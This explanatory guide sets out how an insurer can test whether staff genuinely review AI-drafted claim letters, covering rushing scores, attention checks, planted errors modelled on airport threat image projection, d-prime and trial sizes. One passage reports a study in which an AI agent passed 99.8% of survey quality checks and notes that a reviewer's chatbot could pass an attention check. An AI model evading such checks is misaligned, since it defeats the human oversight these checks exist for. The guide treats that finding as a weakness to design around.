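The rushing score compares each person's seconds per question with everyone else's. Anyone at or above the most common pace scores 0. For anyone faster,

rushing = fastest pace in the group ÷ the person's own pace

Suppose the insurer's fastest reviewer takes 8 seconds a question and the most common pace is 30 seconds. A reviewer who takes 16 seconds scores 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, and one who takes 40 scores 0. This score compares reviewers only with each other, so if most of them tick the boxes without opening the file, the most common pace might be 5 seconds, and someone who takes 6 will look careful. The insurer should instead compare reviewers with the times it recorded when it screened the questions, such as 90 seconds for the question about the amount.

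Even then, time alone can mislead, because an experienced reviewer may check quickly and a tired one may stare at a page without checking it. The mammogram specialists sped up during a session without finding fewer cancers, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment time was only weakly related to accuracy. A very short time is a good reason to look at a reviewer's work, but an ordinary time doesn't show that the reviewer evaluated the output.

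In Barge and Gehlbach's data, 61% of the Lithuanian students and 81% of the Americans showed at least one of the four behaviours, though usually to a small extent. Skipping was the most common, but the insurer's software prevents it. Among the Lithuanians, 21% rushed and 4% gave identical answers to at least one whole block, compared with 36% and 19% of the Americans. Rushing and identical answers were only weakly correlated (about 0.1 in both surveys), so a department that checks only how long reviewers take will miss many of those who give the same answer throughout a block.

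On the insurer's old form, every signed letter has five ticks, so the share of identical answers equals the approval rate. On the rewritten form, a value that recurs too often is a more useful sign that reviewers may not have evaluated the letters. An example is an excess of €300 on every letter for a month when one customer in ten has a different excess.

### Why identical answers can look reliable

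Careless answers can also improve a form's statistics. Survey researchers often report coefficient alpha, a measure of how closely people's answers to related items agree:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items. Suppose the insurer replaced its boxes with five ratings from 1 to 5. A reviewer reads neither of two letters, but rates one 5 on every item and the other 4 on every item. Each item has a variance of 0.25, so the five variances add up to 1.25. The letters' total scores are 25 and 20, which have a variance of 6.25. Alpha is therefore 5 ÷ 4 × (1 − 1.25 ÷ 6.25) = 1, the maximum.

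Barge and Gehlbach found the same thing on a smaller scale. On 17 questions about skills that students had developed, alpha was 0.901 among students who showed no satisficing and 0.974 among the quarter of satisficers with the highest index. Most of the rise came from students who gave identical answers. Without them, alpha in that quarter fell to 0.921. Barge and Gehlbach suggest that some of the others started from their first answer and barely adjusted it.

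Identical answers can also make unrelated things look correlated. Among careful students at the American university, satisfaction with their main subject was almost uncorrelated with interpersonal skills (−0.06), but among the strongest satisficers the correlation was 0.42. An auditor who sees that accuracy, tone and clarity always receive similar ratings should check whether the letters really are alike in those respects before praising the form for consistency.

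### Attention checks

An attention check is a question that people can answer correctly only if they read it. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) tested one that looks like an ordinary question about sports, with boxes to tick. The instructions above it are to ignore the boxes and click on the title. Anyone who ticks a sport or clicks "continue" fails.

In their first full study, 46% of 213 people failed the check. Everyone also said how much they would pay for a can of soda on a hot beach. A random half read that the soda came from a fancy resort, and the rest read that it came from a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people offer more at the resort, but the full sample showed no detectable difference. Those who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. Those who failed showed no significant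 difference, as one would expect if they had missed the two or three words that varied.

A second study moved the check to the start and made people repeat it until they passed. This time, people who had failed at first also offered more for the resort soda, $3.23 against $2.13. This suggests they had been inattentive and could do better, though the comparison is between two separate studies. People who failed in the first study had finished faster, averaging 153 seconds against 191, but rated their own motivation as highly as everyone else did.

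Later researchers have been less enthusiastic. Hauser and Schwarz, in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, argue that a check teaches people to expect tricks, so they think harder about later questions that look tricky. If so, the check changes the behaviour it was supposed to measure. An employer might welcome that change, but there is only weak evidence that it extends to ordinary survey questions. The polling company Ipsos (2022) concluded from an experiment that failing trap questions is less closely related to poor data than many researchers had believed.

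Software can pass these checks too. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of a range of quality checks over 6,000 trials. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger to surveys and conflates different risks. One of these critics works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Their dispute over how many survey answers come from bots doesn't matter to the insurer, who only needs to know that a reviewer's chatbot could pass the check.

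The more basic problem is that passing shows only that the reviewer read the form, not that they evaluated the letter. A reviewer who sees "leave this box empty to show that you are reading" can obey, tick the other boxes and never open the claim file. A failure still gives the insurer a useful warning, but reviewers who complete the form 120 times a day will learn to recognise the trap within a week. To find out whether they evaluated the letter, the insurer has to put the trap in the letter itself.

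### Planting known faults

A seeded error is a known fault that an organisation places in the review queue to measure how often reviewers catch such faults. ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, lists a similar check among its options, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Airports have used the method for decades.

Their version is called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. If it didn't, staff search the bag. The software records each added image as a hit or a miss.

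In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues found that screeners who caught more planted images were also better at finding real prohibited items. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real items through in their bags. A hit rate one standard deviation higher on the images (a typical difference between screeners) went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners caught a larger share of the images than of the real items, so the hit rate is better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

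### What 40 seeded errors can show

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer catches 30 of 40 seeded errors, a catch rate of 75%. Another 40 errors would probably give a slightly different rate. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits small samples, runs from about 60% to 86%. If the insurer repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the reviewer's true catch rate for errors of this kind.

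A colleague who catches 24 of 40 has a rate of 60%, with an interval from 45% to 74%. The 15-point gap between the two reviewers could easily be chance, so the insurer shouldn't discipline one and promote the other because of it.

Buser and colleagues' data make the same point in another way. Reliability, in their sense, is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not luck. On average over the four years, a screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability for any other number:

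new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

where k is the new number of images divided by the old one. For 40 images, k is 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32, and the reliability is about 0.43. If the insurer's reviewers differ from one another about as much as the screeners did, more than half the variation in their scores on 40 seeded errors would be luck.

Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. A reviewer who reads 120 letters a day, 2% of them with seeded errors, would see about 2.4 seeded errors a day. At that rate, seeing 40 would take 17 working days, and seeing 214 would take more than four months. The insurer can learn about the department as a whole much sooner, because ten reviewers together see 240 seeded errors in ten days.

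### Counting false alarms as well

A screener who pressed the button for every bag would catch every planted image. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that, among 333 screeners of cabin baggage, the rate of alarms when no image had been added ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those alarms were for real prohibited items, so the system couldn't measure the actual false-alarm rate. A system for checked baggage could, because half of its test images showed harmless bags.

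The insurer can do better than the cabin system because a supervisor can check whether each letter a reviewer returns was really faulty. Some faulty letters go unnoticed, so the insurer won't know exactly how many were sound, but the error is small because about 114 in every 120 letters are sound.

Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining the two rates in a measure such as d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

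d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The reviewer who catches 50% of faulty letters and returns 5% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.64. A person whose answers don't depend on the letter has a d′ of 0.

This measure separates the ability to tell letters apart from the readiness to flag them. In the earlier calculation, where only the reviewer's threshold moved, the gap between the two rates varied from 58 points to 24, but d′ stayed at about 1.65. Because d′ depends on the same assumption of equal bell curves, which may not hold, the insurer should report both rates alongside it.

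AI checkers need to be tested the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models that audited another model's work. The models caught nearly all the errors when the contrary evidence was visible, but their false alarm rates varied. Counting only the caught errors would have hidden that variation.

### Keeping seeded errors away from customers

A missed threat image is harmless because there is no gun in the bag. A missed error in a claim letter could reach a customer, and the wrong payment could leave the bank. The insurer therefore needs safeguards before it plants anything:

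1. **Use a copy.** Take a settled claim, copy the whole file, change the names and numbers, and put the fault in the copied letter. No customer is then waiting for it.
2. **Block the exits.** Mark the copy in the dispatch and payment systems, where reviewers can't see the mark, so that neither system will release it whatever the reviewer answers. Try this first with faultless copies.
3. **Keep a register.** Have someone outside the team record every seeded error and confirm each evening that all of them have come back.
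4. **Clean the records.** Remove the copies from claim statistics and from any data used to train the AI.

If the insurer instead alters a live letter, the original has to go through the queue for a proper review, just as the screener rechecks the bag.

The insurer should also wait to give feedback until the end of the week, after somebody has settled the real cases. Screeners learn immediately whether an alarm was for a planted image, which may keep them interested in a job where real threats almost never appear. But Buser and colleagues cite a warning that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted threat. A claims reviewer who flags a letter and reads "this was not a test" might similarly conclude that the letter is fine.

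### Making the errors realistic

Screeners have sometimes recognised planted images because they looked artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to search for these flaws instead of weapons.

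The insurer's equivalent would be a copied file with a strange claim number, or a payment of €24,000 for a cracked windscreen. Before using a letter with a seeded error, the insurer could mix it with real letters and ask an experienced handler to pick out the fake. If the handler can do so without finding the error, the letter needs more work.

The kind and size of error strongly affect the catch rate. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores and explanations. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by two to four points on a five-point scale. Experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the two-point alterations and 55% of the four-point ones. Experts who noticed a problem rarely changed their own scores, but they had scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores,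 so keeping their own was often the right response. At the insurer, only the letter counts, so a reviewer who noticed a fault and still signed would have failed.

Missing information may be the hardest kind of fault to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Human reviewers may also overlook omissions, such as a missing paragraph about appeals.

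Whoever runs a seeding programme can therefore get almost any catch rate by choosing which errors to plant. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong figures and 20% of omissions. Their overall catch rate is 55% if the programme plants equal numbers of each, and 76% if it plants four wrong figures for every omission. The insurer should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately and base the mix of planted errors on a record of real faults, including those reported by customers and those found by fully checking randomly chosen letters. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and did not measure false alarms.

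### When reviewers learn the pattern

At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years and passed 90%. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced each year. As most screeners approached a perfect score, the test also became worse at distinguishing between them. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

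Claims reviewers talk to one another, so a memorable seeded error will not stay secret for long. The insurer can measure the effect by adding new errors of the same kinds and difficulty as the old ones. If reviewers catch 85% of the old errors and 60% of the new, the second figure is closer to their true catch rate. The insurer should also vary the number of seeded errors per day, because reviewers who notice that there are always two will relax after finding both.

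Seeded errors also make faults more common, which should help reviewers notice them. Adding 2.4 faults a day raises the share of faulty letters modestly, from 5% to about 7%. But if a better AI had cut the real faults to 1.2 a day, two thirds of all faults would be planted, and the measured catch rate might be higher than the department would achieve without seeding.

### Telling reviewers about it

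Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had altered its scores. Researchers can reveal such changes when a short study ends. An employer running a permanent programme can't keep them secret for long, and staff who discover a secret test may reasonably suspect that every odd letter is a trick. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that planted images measured their performance.

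The insurer should tell reviewers that some letters in the queue contain seeded errors, but not which ones. It should also tell them who will see the results and what the consequences may be. The notice will probably make people more careful, which is welcome in daily work. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. An insurer could likewise offer training to reviewers with low hit rates, but 40 seeded errors are too few to justify anything harsher. It should look at the workload first, since a reviewer who has 80 seconds to check each letter may have missed errors for lack of time.

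### A trial of the form against plain approval

The insurer can use seeded errors to measure how many faults its reviewers catch, but not whether the form is the reason. To test that, it should randomly assign each reviewer to use either the form or only an approve button throughout. If reviewers switched methods from letter to letter, someone who had learned to look up the excess for the form might keep doing so with the button. Both groups should get the same seeded errors, the same notice about them and the same quota.

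Suppose reviewers with the button catch 30% of seeded errors, and the insurer wants to be able to detect a rise to 45%. The number of seeded errors each group needs is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the form made no difference, only one trial in 20 would wrongly show an effect. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the form raises the catch rate from 30% to 45%, four trials in five would detect the improvement. The next bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a smaller improvement takes many more seeded errors. A rise from 30% to 37.5% would need about 620 in each group.

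These figures assume that each seeded error is independent evidence. But if each reviewer sees eight errors, careful reviewers will tend to catch most of them and careless ones will tend to miss most. The intraclass correlation measures this effect as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. At 0, knowing that a reviewer caught one error wouldn't help predict whether they caught the next. At 1, each reviewer would catch all eight or none, so the errors after the first would add no information.

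With a correlation of 0.2, the insurer has to multiply the 160 by a correction called the design effect:

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4

That makes 384 seeded errors in each group, or 48 reviewers with eight each. Giving each reviewer more errors helps less than one might hope:

| Seeded errors per reviewer | Design effect | Reviewers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 | 48 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 39 |
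| 40 | 8.8 | 36 |

Each group needs at least 32 reviewers, however many errors each person sees. The 0.2 is a guess, and the insurer should replace it with an estimate from a pilot. A company with a dozen reviewers can't run this trial alone, but several insurers with similar work could run it together.

The trial must also measure false alarms, because otherwise a form that merely makes reviewers nervous may appear to work. Suppose the catch rate rises from 30% to 45% while the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 10%. In a day's 120 letters, the reviewer stops about one more faulty letter and returns nine more sound ones. The gap between the rates widens from 28 points to 35, but d′, a measure of how well reviewers tell faulty letters from sound ones, falls from 1.5 to 1.2. By that measure, reviewers catch more faulty letters only because they flag far more letters overall.

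Time matters for a similar reason. If the group with the form spends four minutes a letter and the group with the button spends two, the extra minutes may explain the better result, and the insurer could have required them without the form. The form may also cost too much. A reviewer with the button gets through 30 letters an hour, of which 1.5 are faulty, and catches 0.45 faulty letters. A reviewer with the form gets through 15 letters and catches 0.34 faulty ones. The form still protects each customer better, but only if the insurer pays for twice as many hours. A third group, with the button and a required four minutes a letter, would separate the effect of the questions from that of the time, but would need another 48 reviewers.

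Before the trial, the insurer should define what counts as a catch. A reviewer who returns a letter because of its tone has not noticed that the amount is wrong, even though the letter isn't sent. On the rewritten form, software compares the reviewer's figures with the letter, so a letter may be held back without the reviewer ever seeing the mistake. The fairest main measure is whether the faulty letter would have gone out, because that affects the customer. Someone who doesn't know which group a reviewer belongs to should separately judge whether the reviewer identified the planted fault.

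The insurer should spread the eight errors over at least two months and compare the early ones with the late ones, because almost any new form will get some attention in its first week.
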